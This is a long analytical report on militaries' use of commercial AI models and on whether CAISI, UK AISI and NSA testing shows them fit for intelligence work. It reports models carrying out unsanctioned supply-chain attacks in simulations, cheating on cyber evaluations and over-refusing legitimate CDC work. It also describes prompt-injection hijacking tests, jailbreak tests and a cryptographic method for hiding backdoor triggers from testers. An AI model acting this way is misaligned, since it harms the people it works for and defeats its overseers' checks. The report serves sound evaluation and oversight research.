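# Defence use of general-purpose AI models and whether government testing keeps them safe in national security work

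## The models, the work they do and three meanings of "safe"

Armed forces and intelligence agencies use general-purpose AI models to search, translate, summarise and draft, and on some platforms to support command and control. A developer trains a general-purpose model for a wide range of tasks, and the developer or a customer then adapts it to particular ones. The best known are commercial products, namely Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT (the model behind ChatGPT), Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. Two government bodies, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the US Commerce Department and the AI Security Institute (AISI) in Britain, test some of these models before release. Whether their results apply to the system a counterterrorism analyst uses depends on how far that system differs from the tested model, and on what "safe" means.

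### From model to deployed system

A language model takes in text and produces more text. Training on an enormous body of writing produces the model's weights, a large set of numbers that encode patterns in that writing and stay fixed after training. A deployed system is the model together with everything an organisation adds to it for use in one real setting.

Some of the additions are simple. Standing instructions, which the model receives before the user types anything, give it a role, a format and a list of things to decline. Retrieval software searches a document library and puts the relevant passages into the model's input, so the answer can draw on them as well as on what the model learned in training. In June 2026 the Pentagon (the US defence department, officially styled the Department of War since 2025) began connecting the data of GAMECHANGER, its search engine for policy documents,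 to Gemini in this way. Tools go further by letting a model run searches, execute code or send messages. The model can then work through a task in many steps without waiting for a person each time, and people in the field call it an agent.

Further training changes the weights, so strictly speaking it produces a new model. Safeguards are the training, filters and account checks that make a model refuse some requests or block them. A customer may get all, some or almost none of them. Finally, the effect of an answer depends on what users ask, how they check it and what they do next.

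A model's usefulness depends heavily on the software around it, as one US official's complaint shows in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). The official pays for Claude at home and says it takes 20 minutes there to do what takes four hours on government systems. The government portal runs other models, which could explain some of the difference, but the official blames the portal's lack of agents and of connections to other software, and the lack of a model inside the inbox.

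Claude is also the best-documented case of one product used in two settings, because Anthropic and the Pentagon went to court in 2026 over contract limits on its use. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California lists the undisputed technical facts. Suppose someone has a page of intercepted messages, marked secret and written in a regional dialect, and wants a translation and an assessment of whether the writers are planning an attack.

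If that person pastes the page into the public chatbot, which is itself a security breach, three layers of protection apply. Anthropic has trained the model to follow human values and intentions. Separate safeguards monitor in real time for activity that Anthropic considers harmful, and sometimes intervene. The user has also agreed to a usage policy that rules out certain applications. Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* advertises that the government versions "refuse less when engaging with classified information", which suggests that the public model may refuse because of the page's markings.

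An analyst on a classified network, a closed government network for secret material, would have used Claude Gov, which the Pentagon began using in March 2025. Anthropic built these models for national security customers and says they are better at handling intelligence documents and the languages and dialects those customers need. Some of the three layers carry over. The monitoring safeguard gives prompts a risk score, but it cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot see the scores or the prompts. If a translation is wrong, only the analyst is in a position to notice. By January 2026 the usage policy allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but only by contract, because Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing either limit.

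Claude Gov and the public version of Claude share a name and a lineage but differ in nearly everything else. Anthropic says the Claude Gov models went through the same safety testing as its other models, but its announcement gives no results. Test results for the public version would be a poor substitute, because Anthropic changed, among other things, how readily the Claude Gov models refuse requests.

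According to undisputed facts in the order, a deployed model is static. It does not learn or degrade on its own, and Anthropic cannot alter it. Each new version is a whole new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before approving it for use. So if a system starts behaving differently and nobody has replaced the model, the cause lies in the instructions, the documents, the tools or the users.

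Other suppliers arrange things differently, so one customer can end up with quite different systems from different vendors. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* describes a cloud-only deployment in which OpenAI itself runs the safeguards and updates the classifiers, the filters that sort acceptable requests from unacceptable ones.

### How widely defence organisations use them

James Mazol, deputy under secretary for research and engineering, recalled that about 80,000 people in the Pentagon were using generative AI when the second Trump administration took office, on models that the Air Force Research Laboratory and others had developed in-house (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*). The Pentagon turned to commercial models in July 2025, when its AI office, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), awarded contracts worth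 up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The CDAO (2025) said the contracts were for developing "agentic AI workflows", sequences of work that AI agents carry out, across a variety of mission areas. The office was also making models available inside platforms that the Pentagon already ran, including the Maven Smart System, which Palantir built and the Pentagon uses for command and control, battlefield awareness and combining intelligence from many sources.

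In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a portal through which more than three million service members, civilian staff and contractors were to get commercial models, starting with Gemini. By May 2026 the portal had 1.3 million users and had processed more than 57 million prompts, according to CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026). That is about 44 prompts per user over five months, so the average user made little use of it. Kelley (2026), in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*, reported almost 1.7 million users by 2 July. In September Mazol still gave a total of 1.7 million, of whom roughly half a million seemed to use generative AI "pretty much every day". Two days after Mazol spoke, Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reported more users in a single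 week than Mazol had given as the total. Both figures come from senior officials, and they can both be right only if the officials were counting different things.

ChatGPT and Grok joined Gemini on the portal on 31 August 2026. All three are cleared for Impact Level 5, the Pentagon's highest authorisation for sensitive but unclassified data, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). The portal's version of ChatGPT supports document-heavy work in planning, policy, logistics and administration, such as filling in travel forms. The GenAI.mil totals therefore mostly measure office work and provide very little information about intelligence or combat.

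The more important step for that came in May 2026, when the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* announced deals with eight companies: SpaceX (by then the parent of xAI), OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. They are to deploy their products at Impact Levels 6 and 7 "for lawful operational use". Level 6 covers information up to secret, and Level 7 is above it. Anthropic was the only one of the four 2025 contractors missing from the list. By then it was in open dispute with the Pentagon over the limits in its usage policy. Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) noted that it was unclear how the Pentagon would use the tools, beyond the official categories of warfighting, intelligence and enterprise operations.

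Some of it has since come out. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters in September that about 90% of the classified work that had run on Claude had moved to other suppliers, and that all of the Maven work had moved months earlier. He added that Maven's users liked the newer ChatGPT better and found Grok much faster. Those remarks don't address accuracy, and an analyst could like a fast model that is often wrong. A Pentagon official put Maven's users at more than 100,000, according to a report by Harper, but how many of them rely on a language model, and for which decisions, is not public. The public record may also be getting thinner. The AI office became the Super Intelligence Office in the autumn of 2026, and its redesigned website names only two officials. *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent,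 2026) reports that Pentagon spokespersons declined to confirm who ran the Maven programme.

Much less is public about Britain and other US allies. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2022) committed the ministry to adopt AI "at pace and scale". It also described a first use of AI on a British Army operation in May 2021, when soldiers of the 20th Armoured Infantry Brigade tried out a machine-learning engine that sped up planning by processing data on terrain and surroundings. That tool was purpose-built, and the strategy came out some months before ChatGPT. The strategy is evidence that the ministry intended to adopt AI, but it doesn't show which general-purpose models British forces use today.

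### Counterterrorism and counterintelligence work

Counterterrorism means detecting, preventing and responding to terrorist attacks, and finding and acting against the groups that plan them. Counterintelligence means detecting and disrupting spying, sabotage and recruitment by foreign intelligence services, including through people already inside one's own organisation.

Both involve far more text than people can read, which makes language models attractive. A model can translate intercepted messages or seized documents, triage a day's incoming reports so that analysts see the urgent ones first, and summarise a long case file for an officer who has just taken it over. It can also link records, for instance by suggesting that two spellings of a name in two databases belong to one person.

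Mistakes in these tasks differ in how much harm they do and how easily they are caught. An officer given a clumsy summary loses an hour but can go back to the file. If triage wrongly ranks a report last, nobody may ever read it, so the error goes unnoticed. A false link between two records can draw an unconnected person into a terrorism inquiry, and every later search will then return that link as if it were a finding.

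### Three meanings of "safe"

Developers, officials and critics all call these systems safe or unsafe, and they often mean different things by it.

In one meaning, a model is safe if outsiders cannot misuse it to cause mass harm, for example by asking a public chatbot for help with a pathogen or an attack on a power grid. This depends on what information the model can provide, how firmly it refuses, how easily someone can get round the refusal, and who has access to the model. On a classified network, restricted access provides most of the protection. A model that assists with offensive cyber operations would be alarming on the open internet but may be acceptable if only people with security clearances can use it, provided that nobody steals it and no cleared user exploits it for private ends.

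In another sense, a safe system performs reliably and stays under its operators' control. For example, it translates accurately and does not take steps that nobody asked for. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recorded as undisputed that language models can produce responses that conflict with the goals of the people who trained them, or repeat mistaken judgements from their training data, and that the risk grows when a model acts as an agent with little supervision. Safety in this sense depends on the task as well as the system, because the same model may handle English cables very well but do poorly on the dialect that matters for the job.

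The third meaning of "safe" is that operators use the system lawfully and ethically. Testing a model cannot establish this alone, because the same accurate translation can serve a properly authorised inquiry or an abusive one. Lawful use is also not always ethical. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, instructed in January 2026 that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" provision. That makes legality the main test of what a supplier must permit, though the contract language that OpenAI published also requires use to be consistent with "well-established safety and oversight protocols". The UK Ministry of Defence named ethics as well as law, and listed proper use separately from reliability. It wanted the public to trust it both for "the safety and reliability of our AI systems" and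 for "lawful and ethical AI use".

Of the two limits that Anthropic refused to drop, one concerns reliability and the other mainly concerns lawful use. Anthropic objected to lethal autonomous warfare on the grounds that Claude could not yet do it reliably. It objected to mass surveillance of Americans mainly on the grounds that existing law did not anticipate what AI makes possible. It also warned that Claude might collect more about Americans than the user intended, in which case a failure of reliability would lead to unlawful use.

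"Safe" also has a meaning in information security, where an Impact Level certifies that a computing environment may hold data of a given sensitivity. The certification does not cover the accuracy of a system's output, so a system with that clearance can still mistranslate messages.

A system can be safe in one of the three senses and unsafe in another. A model that refuses every question about nerve agents may still misread a threat in a dialect it handles poorly. Safeguards against strangers can also obstruct legitimate work. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts, and Anthropic had to work with the government and outside partners to fix the problem. An agency could also use a system that links records without error to find out which of its own officials have been talking to journalists. That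 system would be reliable and closed to outsiders, but this use would be a serious abuse, and the system's accuracy would make the abuse more effective.

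## What government tests before release measure

Government tests before release mostly measure whether a model could help someone break into computer networks or make a biological or chemical weapon. Defence buyers run further tests before they let staff use a product, and the best-known of these cover information security. Together, these tests leave out much of what an intelligence analyst would want to know, such as how often the system mistranslates a dialect or ranks an urgent report last.

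### How CAISI obtains and tests a model

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency. It began as the US AI Safety Institute. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, re-established it as CAISI in June 2025, according to NIST's list of the centre's releases. In the autumn of 2026 its name changed again, to the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*, or CAISSI. Most of the published test records predate that change.

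CAISI cannot require developers to provide their models, so it relies on voluntary agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first two in 2024. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements gave NIST access to major new models before and after public release but did not provide for telling the public about the tests. CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. It had also renegotiated the earlier agreements to fit the Trump administration's AI policy, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

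In a typical CAISI test, the developer gives CAISI access to a model, often before release and frequently with some or all safeguards removed. CAISI's staff set the model tasks and score the results. Specialists from other agencies may take part and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security that CAISI convenes. The developer is told about the weaknesses and can decide whether to fix them. By May 2026, NIST counted more than 40 completed evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased.

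It is less clear how much of this testing happens on classified systems. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* reported that the models would be tested in classified environments, whereas NIST said only that the agreements "support" such testing. NIST currently describes the centre as leading unclassified evaluations and concentrating on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The centre also looks for backdoors (hidden behaviour set off by a trigger) in foreign models. It is supposed to develop test methods with the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, but its list of subjects does not include intelligence analysis or military planning.

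A CAISI agreement is separate from a defence contract. Anthropic has had a CAISI agreement since 2024 but was not among the eight companies that the Pentagon approved for classified networks in May 2026. Four of those eight (NVIDIA, Reflection, Amazon Web Services and Oracle) were not among the five developers whose agreements CAISI had announced by then. Amazon and Oracle may be there mainly as cloud hosts, but NVIDIA and Reflection build models. As far as the announcements show, a model can go through CAISI testing and still be excluded from classified work, or reach a classified network without being tested by CAISI.

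### Executive Order 14409 and the NSA

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, the leading role in a new testing scheme. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to build a classified benchmark, or standard set of test tasks, for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. They also had to set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides which models qualify, after consulting the national cyber director and several others. Officials only have to consult the Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, on the design.

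A participating developer can ask the government whether a model still under development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", which the government helps to choose. This limited release may come well before the public one. A draft from May allowed up to 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

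Officials finished the detailed framework by 1 August and briefed companies on it three days later. *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, 2026) reported that only participating companies would receive the details. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know, including which models it covers. Sources told Axios for *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) that a covered model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks, but that the last two criteria are not clearly defined. The framework leaves out open models, which anyone can download and run. This matters for defence because NVIDIA and Reflection both develop open models. According to *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026), the NSA's deputy director wants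 access to "all" models but did not name the companies taking part.

Outsiders cannot check the threshold, the tasks or the results. CAISI's published work is probably the best available guide, because Semafor reported in *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* that the framework would mirror evaluations already under way.

Critics on the left and right say the scheme is voluntary in name only. The left-leaning Center for American Progress called it a licensing system in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation had already made the same case in June in *What Should Be Done* (2026), citing two events of that month. First, the administration acted against Claude Fable 5, which the foundation describes as withdrawing public access and the Brennan Center (2026) describes as banning foreigners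 from using the model. Second, OpenAI decided to release GPT-5.6 first to a small number of organisations that the government had vetted. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) says OpenAI did so under pressure from the administration. TechTarget adds that companies bidding for federal contracts may not feel free to decline a review.

A clause in the order rules out reading the testing section as authorising mandatory licensing, but it applies only to that section and doesn't limit the government's other powers. Both events also came before the framework existed, so they are evidence of pressure by the administration, not of how the scheme works. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, objects that the whole order rests on broad executive discretion and bypasses ordinary rulemaking. The critics seem right that a large developer would find it hard to refuse.

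For defence users, though, it makes little difference whether the scheme is a licence. The order's benchmark measures hacking ability, so a model that clears the review could still be poor at translating intercepts. The NSA's double role may matter more. Its director both sets the threshold and rules on each model, and the Federation of American Scientists objects in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that no outsider can catch errors. It proposes using federally funded research centres as independent assessors, which would slow the reviews somewhat. The NSA is also likely to use the models it reviews, and an intelligence agency may want a model because it is good at breaking into networks.

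### Britain's AI Security Institute

UK AISI, called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, has tested leading models since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. It tests them before and after release and passes its findings to the developers, who use them to strengthen safeguards, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. Access is voluntary here too, but Anthropic and OpenAI have given UK AISI non-public tools and details of how their safeguards work.

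The British and American bodies agreed in 2024 to test models jointly, and did so that year with an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The later model reports on NIST's list are all about Chinese models, with American ones as comparisons. UK AISI, by contrast, has published separate evaluations of the American models that Western governments are more likely to buy, including Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

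AISI also tests a wider range of behaviour, including harmful things a model might do without being asked as well as what it could do for a malicious user. It has tested whether models would sabotage AI safety research. In September 2026 it reported that GPT-6 Astra, in simulations, carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people will later install. An agency planning to run an AI agent on its own network would learn more from that finding than from a score for hacking skill, though the simulations did not use that agency's network.

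### Two evaluations from July 2026

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) is a good example of a complete evaluation. GLM-5.2 is a Chinese model with open weights, so anyone can run it on their own machines and alter it. CAISI compared it with three American models: Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The table gives seven of the nine capability scores as percentages.

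| Benchmark | Task | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Turn known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive | Solve hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench | Rewrite a program in another programming language | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fix reported faults in real software | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
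| FrontierScience | Answer science olympiad questions | 74.5 | 79.5 | 79.0 | 83.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Solve advanced school mathematics problems | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |

The models are nearly level on mathematics and far apart on hacking. CAISI also puts all the results on a single scale, where a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. If one model solves a task half the time (odds of 1 to 1), a model 400 points ahead would solve it about 91% of the time (10 to 1). GLM-5.2 scored about the same on this scale as GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model six months older. In hacking alone, it matched Opus 4.6, which was four months older. AISI independently reached a similar estimate, that recent open models are four to seven months behind closed ones.

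CAISI then tested how easily someone could hijack the model. It ran GLM-5.2 as an agent in a simulated office, with tools for reading made-up emails, calendar entries and documents. Some of that material contained planted instructions telling the agent to do something malicious. None of the 31 publicly known attacks it tried worked. When an automated system generated new attacks, GLM-5.2 took longer to hijack than other open-weight models but less time than the American models. This part of the evaluation is closest to intelligence work, because a foreign intelligence service could plant instructions in a document that it expects an analyst's software to read.

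The last part tested refusals. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 30 openly malicious hacking requests, first on their own and then with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a refusal. The model refused most of them either way. But it never refused any of ten ExploitBench tasks, which ask for a working attack without mentioning any bad purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models did, though CAISI did not check whether those answers were correct.

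Two weeks after the date on that report, the two institutes jointly published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which covers a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi K3 scored 32% on the 41 ExploitBench tasks. It never ran code of its choosing on the target, the most serious outcome, while the best models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

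The institutes also had Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. It finished the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable models finished it in six and seven of ten. The institutes point out that the simulation is easier than a real network because it has no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a way through that its builders made sure existed.

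Scores like these are less exact than they look. GLM-5.2 scored 24% on ExploitBench in the joint report but 21.4% in CAISI's own report, and the joint report does not explain the difference. UK AISI has found that an agent's measured capability changes when it is allowed to use more computing, so a fixed limit can make a model look weaker than it is. It also found models cheating in every one of its cyber capability evaluations, which can make them look stronger than they are.

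### What the buyer checks

A defence ministry deciding whether to let its staff use a product asks different questions. Tucker (2026) reported in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* that ChatGPT joined GenAI.mil only after months of security testing. Little is public about those tests, but the general procedure for security authorisation is well known. Assessors check a system against a list of controls, such as who can log in, how the system encrypts and stores data, what it logs and how quickly its operators fix flaws. A senior official then reviews the remaining risks and decides whether to accept them.

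This test covers the whole installation, including the servers and accounts, so in that respect it comes closer than CAISI's work to testing the system people will use. But it assesses data protection and doesn't check whether the answers are accurate.

The public record does not show which tasks the Pentagon and its cloud providers use to test new versions of a model. NSPM-11, the presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 on AI in national security agencies, orders testing of functionality as well as security. CAISI has also agreed with the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency, to support evaluation during procurement for that agency's AI platform.

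The British Ministry of Defence has described a test that comes closer to measuring whether a model is fit for defence work. In November 2025 it announced the AI Model Arena, a pilot platform on which suppliers run their models against defence use cases. The platform is meant to compare up to 100 models at once on performance, reliability, robustness and security, using defence requirements such as JSP 936, the ministry's rules on dependable AI. The idea came from a Royal Navy exercise that tested models from several suppliers side by side. The ministry hoped to have the platform running by March 2026.

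The Defence AI Centre's *Launching the AI Model Arena* is unclear about how much such a comparison would prove. It says the Arena will give the same insight as more intensive reviews in much less time, but also that "more comprehensive testing" will follow before deployment. The second description is more plausible, because the Arena is a way of drawing up a shortlist. The announcement gives no pass marks and does not name the use cases, so readers cannot tell whether they include translating intercepts or triaging reports.

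### Which kind of safety each test addresses

CAISI's hacking and biology tests address misuse, and as far as outsiders can tell, so does the NSA's benchmark. They measure how much help a model could give and, in CAISI's case, how readily it refuses, but not who has access to it.

Testing of reliability and control is patchier. The hijacking test and AISI's simulations check whether a model stays under its operators' control. The benchmarks measure accuracy only in software and science. Neither July evaluation tested whether a model could translate an intercepted message, rank incoming reports or decide whether two names belong to one person. The Model Arena might fill that gap for Britain, depending on its use cases.

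None of these tests addresses lawful and ethical use. A tester could at least check whether a model complies with a plainly unlawful request, such as compiling a file on a journalist's sources, but the July evaluations covered refusals only for hacking and biology.

CAISI's report covers two configurations of the American models, and a defence customer may be using neither. For the capability scores, CAISI switched off the outer filters but left in place the refusals that come from training. For the hijacking and refusal tests, it switched the filters back on to match what the public gets.

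Claude Gov's monitoring safeguard could not block a prompt, so the model is closer to a version tested without filters than to the public chatbot. But the tested version still lacks Claude Gov's altered training, classified documents and tools. CAISI notes that GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5 to 10% lower without a short prompt its developer recommends, which does little more than prescribe a format for the answer. Intelligence reports and search tools could plausibly have a larger effect.

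Testers reply that they are trying to measure raw capability, and that safeguards get in the way. CAISI says it disabled the filters to reduce refusals and so measure "maximal capabilities". If a model refuses to write an attack, a tester doesn't learn whether it could have written one. Safeguards can also fail if somebody finds a new jailbreak, or steals the weights and removes the refusals. Testing without safeguards is therefore a sound way for a government to measure how dangerous a model could become in the wrong hands. But a completed CAISI evaluation does not certify a model for use in the field, and CAISI does not claim that it does.

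Defence buyers can draw a conclusion about their own system from a capability test only when the test shows that the model is unable to do something. A model that cannot attack a network will not attack one from an analyst's office, whatever its instructions and whoever is using it. In 2024 UK AISI published a template for making this "inability" argument about hacking, but the argument works only for weak models. By the summer of 2026, four publicly released closed models had completed the institutes' simulated network attack from start to finish. A buyer of the strongest commercial models therefore has to rely on how they behave, which depends on the instructions, tools and safeguards that the buyer and supplier put around them.

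## Arguments about whether a test result carries over to another use

A buyer who infers from a passed test that a system is safe for a particular mission is making several assumptions. One is that the agency is running the same model that the testers ran, with the same safeguards. The buyer also assumes that the inputs resemble those in the test, that a mistake would do about as much harm as the testers supposed, and that nobody is adapting their behaviour to make the system fail. Moving a model to a classified network weakens all of these assumptions, some much more than others.

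### Which premises break on a classified network

The first premise fails for Claude Gov, because Anthropic altered its training. An agency that installs a commercial model unaltered does run the model that was on the market, but may soon replace it. According to *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026), the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 requires the department to adopt frontier models within 30 days of release. After each replacement, the earlier test results come from a model the department no longer runs.

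Whether a model keeps the same safeguards in a new use depends on the contract, as the difference between Anthropic's and OpenAI's arrangements shows. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that even a safeguard that is kept may behave differently, because it may not have been tested with the deployed system's permissions and components.

The inputs a model receives in use almost always differ from those in its tests, which is known as distribution shift. An analyst's scanned documents and messages in dialect, for example, are very different from CAISI's hacking and science tasks.

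The same answers can be safe enough for one use but not for another, because the stakes differ. Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, collected health and financial advice from three commercial models and had another language model rate its safety on a seven-point scale. The advice scored about 5 ("safe") when the judge had no information about the user. When the judge was told that the user was highly vulnerable, for instance ill, poor and isolated, the same advice scored about 3 ("somewhat unsafe"). The exact scores depend on the judge and its instructions, but the stakes also vary between uses in intelligence work. An error rate that is acceptable for translating trade journals may be too high when a translation helps decide whom to put under surveillance.

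A closed network helps against adversaries because outsiders cannot type prompts into it. But adversaries can still get instructions to the model by planting them in messages that are intercepted or documents that are seized. A foreign intelligence service could also practise attacks on the public version of the same product. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), in *What exactly does “all lawful use” of AI mean?* (2026), warned that classified environments might reduce such risks but would not remove them.

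Some researchers think this list of premises is still too short because it leaves out the people who use the model. In *Testing the Limits*, Shoker and Dorsey (2026) argue that evaluations for military targeting should examine the model together with its data, interfaces, operators, command structure and the speed at which outputs become decisions. They argue that a model that does acceptably on a fixed benchmark may do very differently when people have seconds to judge each of thousands of outputs.

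### Three calculations

When the inputs change between test and use, a system's failure rate can change by at most the total variation distance between the two sets of inputs. The failure rate here is the average score when each answer is scored from 0 (fine) to 1 (failure). The distance is calculated by sorting the inputs into kinds and adding up the increases in share for every kind that is more common in use than in the test. It is 0 if the two mixtures are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. In the worst case, the system fails on all the new inputs and on none of those they replaced, and the failure rate rises by the full distance.

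Suppose the test contains only standard Arabic, but 60% of the messages in use are in a dialect. The distance is 0.6, so a system that failed 2% of the time in the test could fail up to 62% of the time in use. At a distance of 1, the bound allows any failure rate. But a few relevant test cases can lower the bound considerably. If a tenth of the test had been in the dialect, a 2% failure rate overall would mean that at most 20% of the dialect messages failed. The failure rate in use could then be no higher than 12%, leaving aside sampling error and assuming that the dialect messages in the test were typical.

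Somebody also has to measure the distance between the test tasks and the tasks in actual use, which requires samples of both. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) gives a formula for the margin of error. With ten kinds of task, 1,000 samples from testing and 1,000 from use, the estimate is guaranteed only to be within about 0.19 of the true distance, at 95% confidence. It also misses any difference between test and use within a single kind of task. For a classified network, only people with access to the real queries can make even this estimate.

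A system with a perfect test score can still fail in use, even when the inputs match those in the test. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of passing 1,000 independent tests is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which is 5% when p is about 0.3%. Zero failures in 1,000 tests therefore shows, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. A system that handles 10,000 queries a day could still fail about 30 times a day.

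Real test sets tend to provide weaker evidence than this, because testers often write many variations on one template. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives a rough correction. If 1,000 prompts come from 100 templates, and results within a template are even mildly correlated (0.1), the prompts are worth about 526 independent tests. The upper limit on the failure rate then rises to roughly 0.57%, or 57 failures a day.

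A model may fail only when its input contains a particular feature. If one test input in 10,000 contains that feature, there is about a 90% chance that 1,000 tests will all miss it (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰). It takes about 30,000 tests to have a 95% chance of including it at least once. The same feature may be very common on a classified network. A secrecy marking, for example, is probably rare in public test prompts but routine on the documents an analyst handles.

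### Hidden triggers and the limits of black-box testing

*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) builds a general theory on such triggers. In a black-box test, the tester sees a model's inputs and outputs, but not how it works inside. A model has what Srivastava calls latent context conditioning if its output depends on a hidden yes-or-no variable that it computes from the input. The danger arises when the variable is rarely "yes" in tests but often "yes" in use, and the model gives exactly the answers a safe model would give when the variable is "no".

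Suppose first that the tester draws inputs at random from a test set. Srivastava compares a safe model with an unsafe one and asks how well any method could estimate the risk in use. The two models produce identical records until a trigger turns up, so for at least one of them any method's expected error is at least (δL/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ. Here ε is the share of test-set inputs that contain a trigger, δ is the share of inputs in use that do, m is the number of tests, and L is the harm a trigger adds on a scale from 0 to 1. With the one-in-10,000 trigger and 1,000 tests again, if every input in use contains the trigger and every triggered answer is a failure, the best possible estimate would be off by an average of at least about 23 percentage points for at least one of the models.

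A tester might choose each question based on earlier answers. Srivastava proves that this does not always help, using a case where the triggers are scattered so evenly over all possible inputs that no strategy finds them faster than guesswork. But the triggers are then just as rare in use, on average, so with the same numbers the guaranteed error shrinks to about 0.002 of a percentage point. This result is far weaker than the claim in the paper's summary that "no black-box evaluator" can reliably estimate the risk.

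Srivastava uses cryptography to make triggers common in use while hiding them from a tester who may ask anything. The construction relies on a function that nobody can feasibly reverse without a secret key. Whoever controls the deployment holds the key and uses it to put a valid code into every input. A tester without the key cannot produce a valid code, but the proof fails if the tester can run the function forwards. In practice, a saboteur would need influence over both the model and its inputs.

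In Srivastava's analysis, a tester with access to the model's internals can estimate the risk using a probe, a tool that reads the hidden variable. If the probe is right 90% of the time, estimating the risk to within five percentage points with 95% confidence would take about 62,000 samples from use and as many from the test set. The exact figure is somewhat uncertain because Srivastava retracts an earlier version of the formula halfway through the published proof. The bigger obstacle is that a developer or CAISI would not normally have samples from a classified network.

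Srivastava says that these are worst cases and that the bounds do not show that ordinary models behave this way. Perfect concealment seems the least realistic assumption. A model that is weak in one dialect will probably be weak in related ones too, and a tester may notice. The assumption that the tester does not know the conditions of use is fair for CAISI but not for an agency that tests on its own documents. In one of the paper's examples, a self-driving car is tested almost entirely without snow, but its owner lives in a snowy region. No hidden variable is needed to explain that failure, and the remedy is to test in snow. Deliberate backdoors fit the theory better, and so might a model that can tell a test from real use. For a defence buyer, the theory is mainly a reason to test on the network itself, with real material.

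### The case for safety-engineering thresholds

Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer and chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, argues that commercial models should meet the standards that apply to other critical military systems. In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) write that the policy debate has concentrated on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and neglected intelligence, surveillance and targeting, where militaries already use AI. The published government tests largely have the same focus, although they also cover hacking.

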